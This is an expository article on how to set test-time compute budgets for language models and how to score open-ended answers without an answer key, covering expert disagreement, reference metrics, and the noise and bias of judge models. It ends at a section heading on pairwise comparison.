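# Scoring open-ended language model outputs without ground truth, and the problem of choosing a test-time budget

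## What choosing a test-time budget requires

Test-time compute is the computation a language model uses to produce an answer, as opposed to the computation used to train it. Many papers call it inference-time compute. The amount can vary widely for a single model, which may reply at once, reason at length first, or produce many replies of which the user sees one. Extra computation often improves the answer, but it takes time and money. A test-time budget is a limit on this computation for one request, measured in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), samples or money.

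How high to set a test-time budget depends on how much answers improve as the budget increases. For a math problem with a known answer, or a program that has to pass a set of tests, an evaluator can measure the improvement by counting correct answers at each budget. This method doesn't work for open-ended tasks such as essays, legal memos and personal advice, because they have many acceptable answers and no answer key (usually called ground truth) to mark them against.

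### Forms of test-time compute

The simplest way to use more test-time compute is longer reasoning. For example, a model might write five thousand tokens of working instead of five hundred before answering a question about seating eight guests. In parallel sampling, a system draws twenty independent solutions to one problem and returns either the most common answer or the solution that a scoring model rates highest (best-of-N). In search over partial answers, a system scores candidates before any solution is complete. It might write five first steps for a proof, score them, and continue only from the best two. In revision, a model drafts a letter, criticises the draft and writes another.

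*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts these methods by whether the extra computation goes into one line of text (through longer reasoning or revision), a set of finished answers, or competing unfinished ones. The methods fail in different ways. A model working along one line can recover from an early misconception only by correcting itself, while a search that has discarded the beginnings of every right answer cannot get one back, however much more computation it uses. Many practical systems mix these methods, so a budget of "100,000 tokens" is hard to interpret without knowing how the system used them.

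Nor does more computation always help. Revision shows why, with some simple accounting from Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* Let p be the share of first answers that are right, r the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and d the share of right answers that revision spoils. Accuracy then changes by

(1 − p) × r − p × d.

If a model is right 80% of the time, and revision fixes 30% of its errors but spoils 10% of its correct answers, revision lowers its accuracy by two percentage points. The same rates would help a sufficiently weak model, because it has more errors to fix.

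Yang and colleagues also compared methods on 350 tasks in mathematics, programming and computer-based workflows, counting the dollar cost of every model call. On programming, drawing two candidates and keeping the one that passed more of the public example tests turned 31 failures into successes and no successes into failures. A larger budget, used to draw three candidates and have the same model choose among them, produced 18 wins and 61 losses against a single attempt. Much of that loss came from cases where the choosing step returned nothing usable. When they kept the first available program in those cases, a loss of 8.6 points became a gain of 3.6 at the same cost. The benefit of a budget therefore depends on the whole procedure, including how it handles failures.

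### Two meanings of "optimal"

Papers on test-time compute use "optimal" for two different decisions: how to divide a fixed budget among methods, and how large the budget should be.

The best-known definition of the division problem comes from Snell, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Parameters*. Let q be a prompt, N the compute budget, and θ the settings of the method, for example how much of N goes to independent samples and how much to revisions. Target(θ, N, q) is the distribution of answers that the model produces under those settings, and y⋆(q) is the correct answer. The compute-optimal strategy is

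θ⋆(q, N) = arg max over θ of E[ 1{y = y⋆(q)} ], with y ~ Target(θ, N, q).

The term inside the brackets is 1 when the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is the probability of a correct answer. The strategy is the use of N that maximizes that probability for the given prompt.

Nobody can find the exact best settings for each new prompt, so Snell and colleagues approximated them. They sorted competition mathematics problems into five levels of difficulty by the model's success rate over 2,048 samples. They then found the best settings for each level on held-out problems and applied those settings to new ones. Easy problems did best when the whole budget went to revisions, while harder ones often needed a mixture of revisions and fresh attempts. Choosing settings by difficulty could beat plain best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the computation. That figure excludes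 the computation used to estimate difficulty.

The definition uses the correct answer y⋆(q), and so did the first method of sorting problems by difficulty. For deployment, where no correctness checker is available, the researchers instead sorted problems by the average score from a trained verifier, a model that predicts whether a solution is right. This kept most of the benefit at low budgets and less of it at high ones, but the researchers could measure that only because they still had the correct answers to grade the results against.

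In all of this N is given. METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, took up the other decision in a July 2026 note on capability metrics. METR writes s(x) for the score that a system reaches at expenditure x, and U(s, x) for the value to the user of getting score s after spending x. The best budget is the x that maximises

U(s(x), x).

In the simplest case, utility is the dollar value of the score minus the dollars spent, so spending should rise until one more dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of improvement. *CODA* (2026), a paper on adaptive reasoning length, applies the same rule to tokens. It defines utility as the probability of a correct answer minus λ times the cost of the tokens, so the model should continue while further tokens raise that probability by more than λ times their cost.

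The best budget is sensitive to λ, the penalty on computation. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) shows this with the model and problems held fixed. With no penalty, it is best to continue reasoning until accuracy peaks. At λ = 0.5, stopping at about 6,000 tokens saves roughly half the computation for a loss of about 6% in accuracy, and at λ = 1.0 the best stopping point falls to about 2,000 tokens. Even with no penalty, there is a limit to useful reasoning, because the models sometimes changed correct answers after reasoning for a long time.

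METR also lists metrics that don't require stating a price. An evaluator can report the score at a fixed expenditure, or the score at the point where the curve flattens. The first option assumes that a budget has already been chosen. The second is less objective than it looks, because someone has to choose the slope below which the curve counts as flat, and that choice implicitly sets a price on further gains in score. Some curves also don't flatten within any range tested so far.

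### A case with a checker

Suppose each sample from a model solves a given problem with probability 0.2, independently of the others. A perfect checker recognises a right answer at no cost. A right answer is worth $1, and each sample costs $0.02. How many samples should the buyer order if they must order them all in advance?

The Nth sample matters only if the previous N − 1 all failed, which happens with probability 0.8^(N−1). It then succeeds with probability 0.2, so it adds 0.2 × 0.8^(N−1) to the chance of having a right answer. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) uses this marginal value to divide attempts among problems. If a right answer is worth a dollar, the 11th sample is worth 2.1 cents and the 12th is worth 1.7 cents. Each sample costs 2 cents, so the best N is 11.

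| Samples ordered | Chance of a right answer | Value of the last sample | Total cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0 cents | 2 cents | 18.0 cents |
| 5 | 67.2% | 8.2 cents | 10 cents | 57.2 cents |
| 10 | 89.3% | 2.7 cents | 20 cents | 69.3 cents |
| 11 | 91.4% | 2.1 cents | 22 cents | 69.4 cents |
| 12 | 93.1% | 1.7 cents | 24 cents | 69.1 cents |
| 20 | 98.8% | 0.3 cents | 40 cents | 58.8 cents |

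Any budget between 8 and 14 samples comes within about two cents of the highest net value, so a rough estimate of the curve would do nearly as well as an exact one. The value placed on a right answer matters more. At 50 cents, the best budget falls to 8 samples, and at $10 it rises to 21.

The buyer does better if the checker can run after each sample. Sampling until the checker accepts takes five attempts on average and costs 0.02 / 0.2 = $0.10, for a net value of 90 cents. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) compares models by this expected cost per correct solution and found that common inference-time techniques typically raise it. A technique that raises it can still be worthwhile. Eleven samples ordered together cost 24 cents per right answer, against 10 cents for a single sample, but they leave the buyer 51 cents better off than a single sample does.

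If the buyer samples one attempt at a time, the limit of 11 no longer applies. As long as the buyer is certain that each attempt has a 0.2 chance of success, the next one is still worth 20 cents after any number of failures. In practice nobody is certain, and every failure is some evidence that the problem is harder than it looked, so the buyer should stop once the estimated chance of success on the next attempt falls below 2%. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) extends this kind of stopping rule to graded rewards whose distribution the system has to learn while sampling. Its rule matched fixed best-of-N with 15–35% fewer generations on average, although the reward in those experiments was a model's score.

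When problems vary in difficulty, we again have to decide how to divide the budget among them. At the same prices, the best number of samples to order in advance is 3 for a problem that the model solves 80% of the time, 11 for one it solves 20% of the time, and 18 for one it solves 5% of the time. For a problem it solves 1% of the time, the best number is zero, since even the first sample is worth only a cent. Bae shows that the best division of a fixed total generally gives the most attempts to problems of intermediate difficulty. He also found that at least 13 of 221 papers on allocating compute give the most to the hardest inputs. On hard workloads, the best published rule of that kind captured at most 13% of the available gain. Bae's results cover tasks with a pass-or-fail check, and he makes no claim about open-ended generation.

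The calculation relied on three things. First, the buyer could recognise success, and so could return the one right answer out of eleven and discard the other ten. Second, the score was a probability, so gains from different samples and problems could be added together. Third, each right answer had a price, $1. That figure has to come from whoever wants the answer, but the checker defined the unit being priced.

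### Why a ranking is not enough

A probability is an unusually convenient score. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) distinguishes between kinds of scale, which helps show what other scores may lack. On an ordinal scale, the numbers give only the order. Stevens's example is the hardness scale for minerals, where a higher number means a harder mineral, but the step from 3 to 4 need not equal the step from 4 to 5. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, equal differences in the numbers represent equal differences in the quantity measured.

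A scale's type depends on which changes to its numbers lose no information. On an ordinal scale, any relabelling that keeps the order is allowed. On an interval scale, the only changes allowed are multiplying by a positive constant and adding another constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Relabelling that keeps the order never changes which item is at the median, but it can change which item is at the mean.

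Picking one output from a pool requires only the order of the scores. As Hariri and colleagues point out, best-of-N returns the same answer under any strictly increasing transformation of the scores. Choosing a budget requires more than order, because a budget normally applies to many prompts, and a larger one may improve some answers and worsen others. For example, a model graded from 1 to 5 on two prompts might score 3 on both with a small budget, and 5 on one and 2 on the other with a large budget. The large budget then has the higher mean, 3.5 against 3. If the five grades are relabelled as 1, 2, 6, 7 and 8, which keeps their order, the small budget has the higher mean, 6 against 5. If the grades carry only order, neither labelling is more correct than the other, and we cannot tell from the data which budget is better.

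The share of right answers avoids this difficulty, because each problem contributes a 0 or a 1 and the total is a count of problems solved. Adding up solved problems still involves a judgment, since it treats them as equally valuable. METR also notes that where reliability matters, going from 95% to 100% can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%. The probability is a sound measurement in both cases, and such preferences belong in the utility function U.

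Researchers dispute how much harm averaging grades does in practice. Stevens held that, strictly, nobody should average ordinal data, but he allowed the practice "a kind of pragmatic sanction" because it often leads to fruitful results. He wrote that the error grows as the steps on the scale become more unequal. Researchers who evaluate search engines have argued about this more sharply. They average a quality measure over many queries, which is close to averaging grades over prompts. *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (2021) holds that such averages are "problematic at best" when the queries do not share one interval scale, as happens with recall, the share of relevant documents that a search finds. Moffat objected, and *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"* (2022) replied that having a rationale for assigning numbers does not make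 the steps between them equal.

*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) applies the strict view to language models. It warns that leaderboards routinely treat ordinal scores as interval data, which can systematically invert estimated effects, and that collecting more data does not fix this. It proposes a statistical model that estimates the spacing between grades, the difficulty of each item and the severity of each rater. The strict view seems right about what a ranking alone can establish, but not every average of grades misleads. If a larger budget improves the grade on every prompt, its average will be higher under any relabelling that preserves the order of the grades. Averages can mislead when a larger budget raises some grades and lowers others, or when a small gain has to be weighed against the extra compute, because these comparisons depend on the size of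 each change as well as its direction.

### Budgets measured on checkable tasks

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), is one of the broadest measurements of this kind, with up to 12 models tested on seven benchmarks. The main experiment tested Anthropic's Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. The other two benchmarks drew on earlier cybersecurity tests of an overlapping set of models, the newest of which was Mythos Preview from April 2026.

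All models in the main experiment used the same software framework, with token caps far above those in most published evaluations. When a run grew too long for the model's context window, a summary replaced its earlier parts. After submitting an answer, the model could refine it or try something else, up to 999 times. In one condition, the feedback after each submission showed whether the model had succeeded or, on the medical benchmark, its partial score. In the other, the feedback confirmed only that the answer had been saved. Each model ran five times per task in each condition.

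The table shows the mean gain, pooled across the two conditions, when the test-time budget increases from the usual published value to the cap. Where publications differ, the published value is the upper end of their range.

| Benchmark | Scoring | Usual budget | Cap | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Judge model, right or wrong | 64,000 tokens | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
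| FrontierMath | Code that verifies the answer | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Software tests | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software tests | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench (Hard) | Judge model with a physicians' rubric | 16,000 tokens | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because evaluators already run these tests at millions of tokens, so the comparison starts from a high budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 summary of the institute's work, reports a rise of about 25% on software engineering tasks between 1 million and 10 million tokens. About 8% of the institute's cybersecurity tasks required budgets of at least 10 million tokens to solve. FrontierMath's large average gain is based on only 12 problems and varies widely between models.

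Newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets. McFadyen and colleagues attribute this mainly to the models solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably; savings in tokens per solution were less consistent. The best way to use a given budget also differed by task. Splitting the budget into ten shorter runs raised the success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 63% to 65% on FrontierMath.

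These figures depend on knowing which answers succeeded. The split-budget comparison counts a task as solved if any of the ten runs solves it. The curves behind the table use each run's best submission so far, so replacing a good answer with a worse one doesn't lower a run's score. When the researchers instead counted the first or the last submission in runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models reached good answers and then moved away from them.

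HealthBench is the closest of the seven to an open-ended task. It asks for medical advice in free text, and a judge model (a language model prompted to rate answers) marks each reply against a rubric, a list of criteria that physicians wrote for that conversation. All six models' scores levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens. Yet splitting the cap into ten runs raised the share of replies above a set threshold from 50% to 78%, assuming one could pick out the good run. So the models could produce better answers than their typical ones, even though longer runs did not produce them.

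McFadyen and colleagues leave the cause of the flat curve open. The models may have lacked the medical knowledge that further reasoning would need, the judge may have been unable to distinguish good answers from better ones, or the framework may have been a poor fit for the task. AISI suggests a more general pattern, in which computation helps most where a system can check its own work and little where feedback is weak. One benchmark cannot separate these explanations. A small budget was right if the answers had stopped improving, but if they were still improving and the judge failed to detect it, the flat curve is little help in choosing one.

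### The claim about open-ended tasks

For an essay or a legal memo, there is no y⋆(q) to put into Snell and colleagues' formula, and s(x) in METR's formula has no obvious meaning. One might conclude that an optimal test-time budget is impossible to define without ground truth, however carefully anyone measures. On this argument, open-ended tasks lack three things that checkable tasks provide. The first is a way to recognise success, without which a system cannot tell which of its samples to return or when to stop drawing them. The second is a way to add up gains on different prompts, because the scores give at best an order. The third is a unit of quality that could be given a price.

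## What counts as a good answer when there is no answer key

An open-ended task can have a grading standard without having an answer key. The claim that such tasks have no optimal budget confuses the two. In German law exams, for example, no key can list every acceptable solution, and an examiner must not mark a defensible, well-argued solution wrong because it departs from the model solution. The examiner must still grade every script by the same standard. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of methods for grading legal writing, contrasts two views of such grades. Researchers in language processing usually treat an automatic grader as a predictor of the grade a person would give. In examination law, a grade applies a stated standard to an answer, and the examiner has to be able to justify it.

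Evaluating an open-ended task starts with writing down what is being measured, for whom, and by whose judgement. "Would a senior employment lawyer at this firm send this memo to the client unchanged?" can be answered with some of that lawyer's time, whereas "Is this memo good?" is too vague to answer. The true quality of a model's answer is how good it is by the stated standard. A proxy score is any number used in place of true quality, such as a judge model's rating, and it can be badly wrong even when the standard is clear.

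How much people agree also depends on what they are asked to judge. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians' agreement on whether answers were correct averaged 0.60, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Their agreement on the questions' difficulty was only 0.21.

### Four reasons for a missing key

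Some requests, such as one for a metaphor about time, have many equally good answers. No amount of test-time compute will find the single best metaphor, because there isn't one. Compute can be used to establish that two metaphors are about equally good, which is useful to know. But there is no benefit if a larger budget only replaces one good metaphor with another.

Competent people sometimes disagree about which answer is better. Two experienced analysts may value the same company using different growth rates, each with good reasons. Hiring more analysts would show the range of professional opinion more clearly but wouldn't reduce it to one number. Extra money or time removes only disagreement caused by haste or missing information.

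In other cases, experts could check the facts, but their time costs too much. A legal memo might cite sixty court decisions, and a lawyer paid for enough hours could determine whether each one supports the point it is cited for. In *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work, experts took over an hour on average to compare each set of deliverables. *JudgmentBench* (2026), which collected lawyers' ratings of answers to legal tasks, used about $48,500 worth of attorney time.

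Finally, the result of following an answer may become clear only later, as with a treatment plan. Even then, one outcome is weak evidence, because a patient may recover despite a poor plan and nobody can observe how the same patient would have done under a different one. Records of many patients, or better, a randomised trial, can show which kind of plan works best. These results come too late to set the budget for the original request, but they can inform budgets for similar ones.

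A single piece of work can lack a key for several of these reasons at once. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) study the spreadsheets that analysts build to value companies in *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth*. Some parts of these spreadsheets have a key, because past figures must match the accounts and the balance sheet must balance. A revenue forecast can be compared with the actual figure a year or two later. The rate for discounting future cash flows is a matter of judgement. Their benchmark, GAUGE, uses code to score 29 of its 56 items, a judge model for 23, and numerical rules for 4. Two of those rules compare the agent's figures with the range that professionals use. Evaluators of other open-ended tasks can also divide up the scoring this way, and save expert judgement for the parts that need it.

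### Why comparison with a reference text fails

Before judge models, researchers often scored generated text by comparing it with a reference text written by a person. BLEU, introduced in 2002 for machine translation, calculates the share of the generated text's word sequences that also occur in the reference, separately for sequences of one, two, three and four words. The score is the geometric mean of the four shares, reduced if the generated text is too short. ROUGE, introduced in 2004 for summaries, is a family of measures. The simplest, ROUGE-1, is the share of the reference's words that occur in the generated text.

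Suppose someone asks what to do about a job offer that expires tomorrow, and the reference answer is "Ask for another week before you decide." The table shows how two other answers score against this reference.

| Answer | ROUGE-1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| "Tell them you need more time to think." | 1/7 = 0.14 | 0 |
| "Never ask for another week before you decide." | 7/7 = 1.00 | 0.84 |

The first answer gives nearly the same advice as the reference, but the only word they have in common is "you". The second answer gives the opposite advice and gets a nearly perfect score.

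Overlap with a reference is more informative in translation, where the source text fixes most of the content. BLEU also accepts several references, and its designers meant it to be averaged over a whole test set. For an essay or a piece of advice, no practical set of references covers the acceptable answers. BERTScore, a later metric, uses a language model to match words by meaning, but it still measures closeness to a reference text. Nagl cites a study of legal summaries in which experts' scores correlated with ROUGE at only 0.13 to 0.21, and with BERTScore at 0.07. In another study, of case-law analyses, the model with the highest ROUGE score also had the highest rate of unsupported citations.

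Word overlap is still useful when the aim is to write as a particular person would, because that person's choice of words is part of what the evaluator wants to match. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compares outputs with text the target user wrote, using a version of ROUGE that rewards words in the same order. The user might still have been just as happy with a different text.

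### How much people disagree

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest sets of repeated ratings for open-ended answers. It introduces Infinity-Chat, a collection of about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots. For 50 of the requests, 25 people rated each of 15 answers from 1 to 5. Each of 500 pairs of answers also received 25 judgements, for a total of 31,250 ratings and judgements. The raters often disagreed, and for some pairs their votes were split almost evenly across the options.

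Jiang and colleagues then tested how well models' scores tracked the average human rating. Across all 750 answers, the correlation averaged 0.31 for judge models and 0.33 for reward models, which are trained, usually on human preferences, to give an answer a single score. On the 30 answers whose human ratings varied most, measured by entropy, the correlation fell to 0.07 for judge models and −0.07 for reward models.

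This is weaker evidence of a failure to handle contested answers than it seems, because the result depends on how one selects those answers. When the researchers selected the 30 answers with the fewest raters in the majority, the reward models' correlation was 0.38, slightly higher than on the full set. Thirty answers is also a small sample. Part of the fall in correlation may be arithmetic, because answers with ratings spread evenly from 1 to 5 all average near 3, which leaves little variation for a model to track. The judges, versions of GPT-4o and Prometheus, are also now old. More recently, *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) had five people label each item, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the items. A judge model again matched people less well where they agreed less with each other.

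*Artificial Hivemind* is better known for its claim that language models give very similar answers to open-ended requests. If so, drawing more samples would be less useful because they would add few new ideas. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute the evidence in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* Jiang and colleagues treated a similarity above 0.8 as a sign of repetition, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to the same request have a median similarity of about 0.7 even when they express different ideas. The original study also had no human answers for comparison. The new data still contained plenty of repetition, with 80.5% of 750 metaphors about time comparing it to a river. The criticism doesn't affect the original study's human ratings.

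Experts disagree too. In both *GDPval* and *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial tasks, experts agreed on 71% of comparisons. But this figure doesn't distinguish opposite preferences from cases where one expert sees a small difference and another sees none. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) separates the two for 120 pairs of answers. In 63% of the cases where two raters differed, one called a tie. When both chose a winner, they agreed well. Much of the apparent disagreement may therefore come from answers that are about equally good.

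To measure how much professionals disagree, Lu and colleagues treated one analyst's valuation model of a company as the answer key and counted how many of another analyst's figures fell within set tolerances, such as 5% for revenue and 10% for the share price. Over 108 such comparisons, the median score was 0.33. Analysts agreed most on the risk-free interest rate, which they can largely read off the market, with 66% of comparisons within tolerance. The overall discount rate, which depends on several judgements, was within tolerance in 13% of comparisons.

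Despite this disagreement, some valuations are better than others. On GAUGE, senior analysts averaged 88.3 out of 100, junior analysts 66.0 and finance students 43.2. Experienced analysts have some advantage because the benchmark's ranges come from professional workbooks, but code checks determine more than half of the scored results.

Some disagreement among raters comes from how the task is written. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed physicians' judgements of whether replies met particular criteria in HealthBench, the medical benchmark whose scores barely rose with larger budgets. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases overall, and in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous. They disagreed in only 13.4% of cases where the medical question itself was uncertain, almost the same as the 13.2% for cases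 with no uncertainty. Adding the missing details to a task may therefore reduce disagreement more cheaply than hiring more raters.

But these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Most cases had just two graders, and no physician graded the same case twice, so the data cannot show how much of the rest comes from lasting differences of opinion and how much from inconsistency.

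Averaging helps with both, if the aim is to measure a group's overall view. Let r be the reliability of one rater, meaning roughly how well that rater's grades would match those of another rater from the same group. If the raters' errors are independent, the average of k raters has reliability

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

In a 1968 study that Nagl cites, 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability of a single professor's grades was 0.58, and the reliability of the average across all 17 was 0.96, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts. The formula gives 0.87 for five professors. Hiring enough experts can therefore produce a stable average even when their individual grades differ a lot.

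An average rating can be stable and still match almost no rater's opinion. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) found that repeated ratings of the same answer often form separate clusters, some high and some low. An average of 3 out of 5 might mean that everyone found the answer mediocre, or that half the raters loved it and half hated it.

### Three targets that can pick different winners

An evaluator can score an answer by a group's average preference, a named expert standard, or one user's preference. Suppose a tenant asks how to recover a deposit from a landlord. Reply A is a short, friendly letter for the tenant to send, and Reply B explains the legal position in detail. Three people rate both replies from 1 to 5.

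| Rater | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| The tenant who asked | 5 | 1 |
| Another tenant | 3 | 4 |
| A housing lawyer | 3 | 4 |
| Average | 3.67 | 3.00 |

Reply A has the higher average score, and the tenant who asked prefers it. Reply B is better by the lawyer's standard, and it would also be better for the user if the other tenant had asked.

Even "average preference" is ambiguous here, because B wins the vote by two to one. The average also depends on the spacing between grades, so changing their numerical values without changing their order can put B ahead. An evaluator who uses average preference therefore has to state how to combine the ratings and whose to include. Jiang and colleagues' raters, for example, were all native English speakers, and nearly three-quarters were American or British.

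Suppose a small budget tends to produce replies like A and a large one replies like B. The extra computation then improves the answer by the lawyer's standard but makes it much worse for the tenant who asked. A more accurate judge model would not make these results agree, because neither is a measurement error.

The right target depends on what the answers are for. Average preference suits a product that gives everyone the same kind of answer, while a named expert standard, perhaps in the form of written criteria, suits work where mistakes are serious and the user may not notice them. Experts' own preferences are an imperfect substitute for such a standard. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), investment bankers chose between pairs of AI-generated deliverables. When the researchers later asked the bankers about criteria they might have forgotten, many admitted missing critical checks, such as whether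 key spreadsheet values came from formulas or had been typed in.

One user's preference is the natural target for a personal assistant, but a scorer trained on general preferences may measure it poorly. Ma and colleagues drew many candidate texts for each user and used general reward models to pick one. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen text soon stopped getting closer to the user's own writing. When they instead picked the candidate closest to that writing, the match kept improving. The larger budget therefore produced better candidates by the user's standard, but the general reward models failed to select most of them.

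## Scoring with a judge model, one answer or two at a time

Hiring experts to grade every answer at every budget costs too much, so most evaluations of open-ended tasks use judge models. An evaluator can ask a judge to score each answer on a scale by itself, or to pick the better of two answers, which gives only their order.

### Scoring one answer

Single-answer scoring in its current form dates from 2023. In MT-Bench, a set of 80 chatbot tasks, GPT-4 read a question and one answer and gave a score from 1 to 10. For mathematics, reasoning and coding questions, it also saw a reference answer. G-Eval, a method tested on summaries, had the judge reason step by step before scoring and used the probabilities the model assigned to the possible scores. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) notes that GPT-4's judgements on MT-Bench matched human preferences well in aggregate, but that the G-Eval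 paper did not study how much scores varied from run to run.

Evaluators still follow much the same steps, now often with reasoning models as judges. They start with a prompt that states the standard. For the employment memo in the previous section, it might ask how ready the memo is to go to the client unchanged, from 1 (start again) to 10 (send it now). The prompt affects how well the scores distinguish between systems. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) scored the same MT-Bench questions with a generic 0–5 instruction and with MT-Bench's own instructions, scale and reference answers. Differences between the systems under test accounted for 4.8% of the variation in scores under the generic instruction and 8.4% under MT-Bench's own, with no extra judge calls. The rest of the variation came from the questions, the judges and chance.

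The choice of scale can also shift the scores. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten current reasoning models rate the sentiment and toxicity of over 500 sentences each, using four scales. They converted all ratings to a 1–7 range and compared them with human averages. The finer scales, 0–1 with decimals and 0–100, had a mean error of 0.44 points, compared with 0.55 for the two seven-step scales. On the scale from −3 to 3, judges overrated toxicity by 0.31 points on average, probably because they read zero as "neutral" and not as the midpoint. Short sentences are much easier to rate than memos, so the errors are likely to be larger for memos. An evaluator comparing budgets should keep the prompt and scale the same throughout.

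The prompt should ask for the judge's reasons before the score, because a model writes from left to right and reasons written after a score cannot affect it. The evaluator can then take the score that the judge writes, or calculate an expected score from the token probabilities:

expected score = Σ k × p(k),

where p(k) is the probability that the model assigns to score k. Suppose a judge gives one memo a 10% chance of a 6, 50% of a 7 and 40% of an 8, and gives another memo 30%, 60% and 10%. Both memos would usually get a 7, but their expected scores are 7.3 and 6.8. For a yes-or-no question, *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) does the same with the tokens "1" and "0", and uses the probability of "1" as the score.

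Some providers do not reveal these probabilities. Even when they do, the probabilities depend on the reasoning the judge has just written, which may differ in another run. The alternative is to call the judge several times on the same answer and average the scores, but this works only if each call produces a new reply. The service that relayed Anand's requests at first returned stored copies of earlier replies for 99.8% of the repeated calls, which would have made the judges look perfectly consistent to anyone who missed it.

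### How much of a score is noise

Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) give a simple way to measure this in *Thomson*, a technical report from the information company Thomson Reuters. They used judge scores as rewards to train a model for legal and other professional work, so they needed to know whether a judge could reliably tell apart several answers to the same prompt. They collect several answers to each prompt and score every answer several times with identical calls.

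The variance among repeated scores of the same answer, averaged over all answers, is the judge's noise, σ²_judge. Next, take one score per answer and calculate the variance across the answers to each prompt. This spread, σ²_single, mixes real differences between answers with noise. Subtracting the noise leaves σ²_answers, the variance of the scores that the answers would get if the judge could score them endlessly. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) then follows from

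SNR² = σ²_answers / σ²_judge = σ²_single / σ²_judge − 1.

For example, suppose the answers' long-run average scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, and repeated scores of a single answer have a standard deviation of 1.0. The variance across single scores is 0.25 + 1.00 = 1.25, so SNR² is 1.25 / 1.00 − 1 = 0.25 and the SNR is 0.5. The single scores have a standard deviation of 1.12, only slightly more than the 1.0 that a judge scoring at random with the same noise would produce.

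Averaging m independent calls divides the noise by √m. Four calls reduce it from 1.0 to 0.5 and raise the ratio from 0.5 to 1. The last column of the table gives the chance that the averaged scores rank two random answers in the same order as the judge's own long-run averages. This assumes that both the noise and the differences between answers follow a normal distribution.

| Calls averaged | Remaining noise | Signal-to-noise ratio | Pairs in the right order |
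|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 65% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1 | 75% |
| 16 | 0.25 | 2 | 85% |
| 64 | 0.125 | 4 | 92% |

Doubling the ratio takes four times as many calls, and whether that is worthwhile depends on what the scores are for. Choosing one of several answers to a single prompt requires a high ratio, but a lower one is enough for estimating the average quality at each budget, because noise also averages out over prompts. With 400 prompts and one call per answer, noise of 1.0 contributes only 0.05 to the uncertainty of the average. If new prompts and answers are easy to obtain, scoring them is a better use of additional judge calls than scoring the same answers again.

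How much a judge's scores vary between repeated runs depends on what it is asked. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that when a judge marked ten fixed solutions ten times each against narrow yes-or-no criteria, the marks agreed 98.3% of the time. Broader measures can be less stable. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, repeated its judge calls ten times on 200 items per task. The remaining uncertainty was small enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but about as large as the gaps between models ranked next to each other. A single model's scores at adjacent budgets may well be that close together too.

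### What averaging leaves behind

Averaging removes noise but not bias. If a judge gives every long answer an extra point, that point will remain in the average however many calls are made. Such a judge can even have a high signal-to-noise ratio, because it consistently separates long answers from short ones. Chen and colleagues therefore use the ratio only as a quick first screen, to reject judge prompts and models whose scores are mostly noise. They check separately whether differences in score match differences in quality as domain experts see them. They call the ratio an imperfect diagnostic, though in their experience it helped predict whether a model would improve when trained on a given reward.

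More prompts don't remove bias either. Anand shows this with a standard model from educational testing, fitted to about 350,000 judgements. Let σ²_s be the variance between systems' average scores, and σ²_sj the variance due to particular judges favouring particular systems. With one judge and unlimited prompts, the reliability of the scores can rise no higher than

σ²_s / (σ²_s + σ²_sj).

The number of prompts does not appear in this formula. For Anand's generic 0–5 instruction and a pool of six current judges, the limit was 0.80 on MT-Bench questions and 0.92 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. When he added a deliberately weak judge, an old one, and a duplicate, the limits fell to 0.60 and 0.79. By convention, 0.8 counts as adequate. Adding judges averages out the leanings that differ between them, but not those they all share.

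In a comparison of budgets, the "systems" are the same model run at different budgets. If the judge gives higher scores to the style that comes with longer reasoning, scores will rise with the budget, and adding more prompts won't remove this bias.

### Comparing two answers

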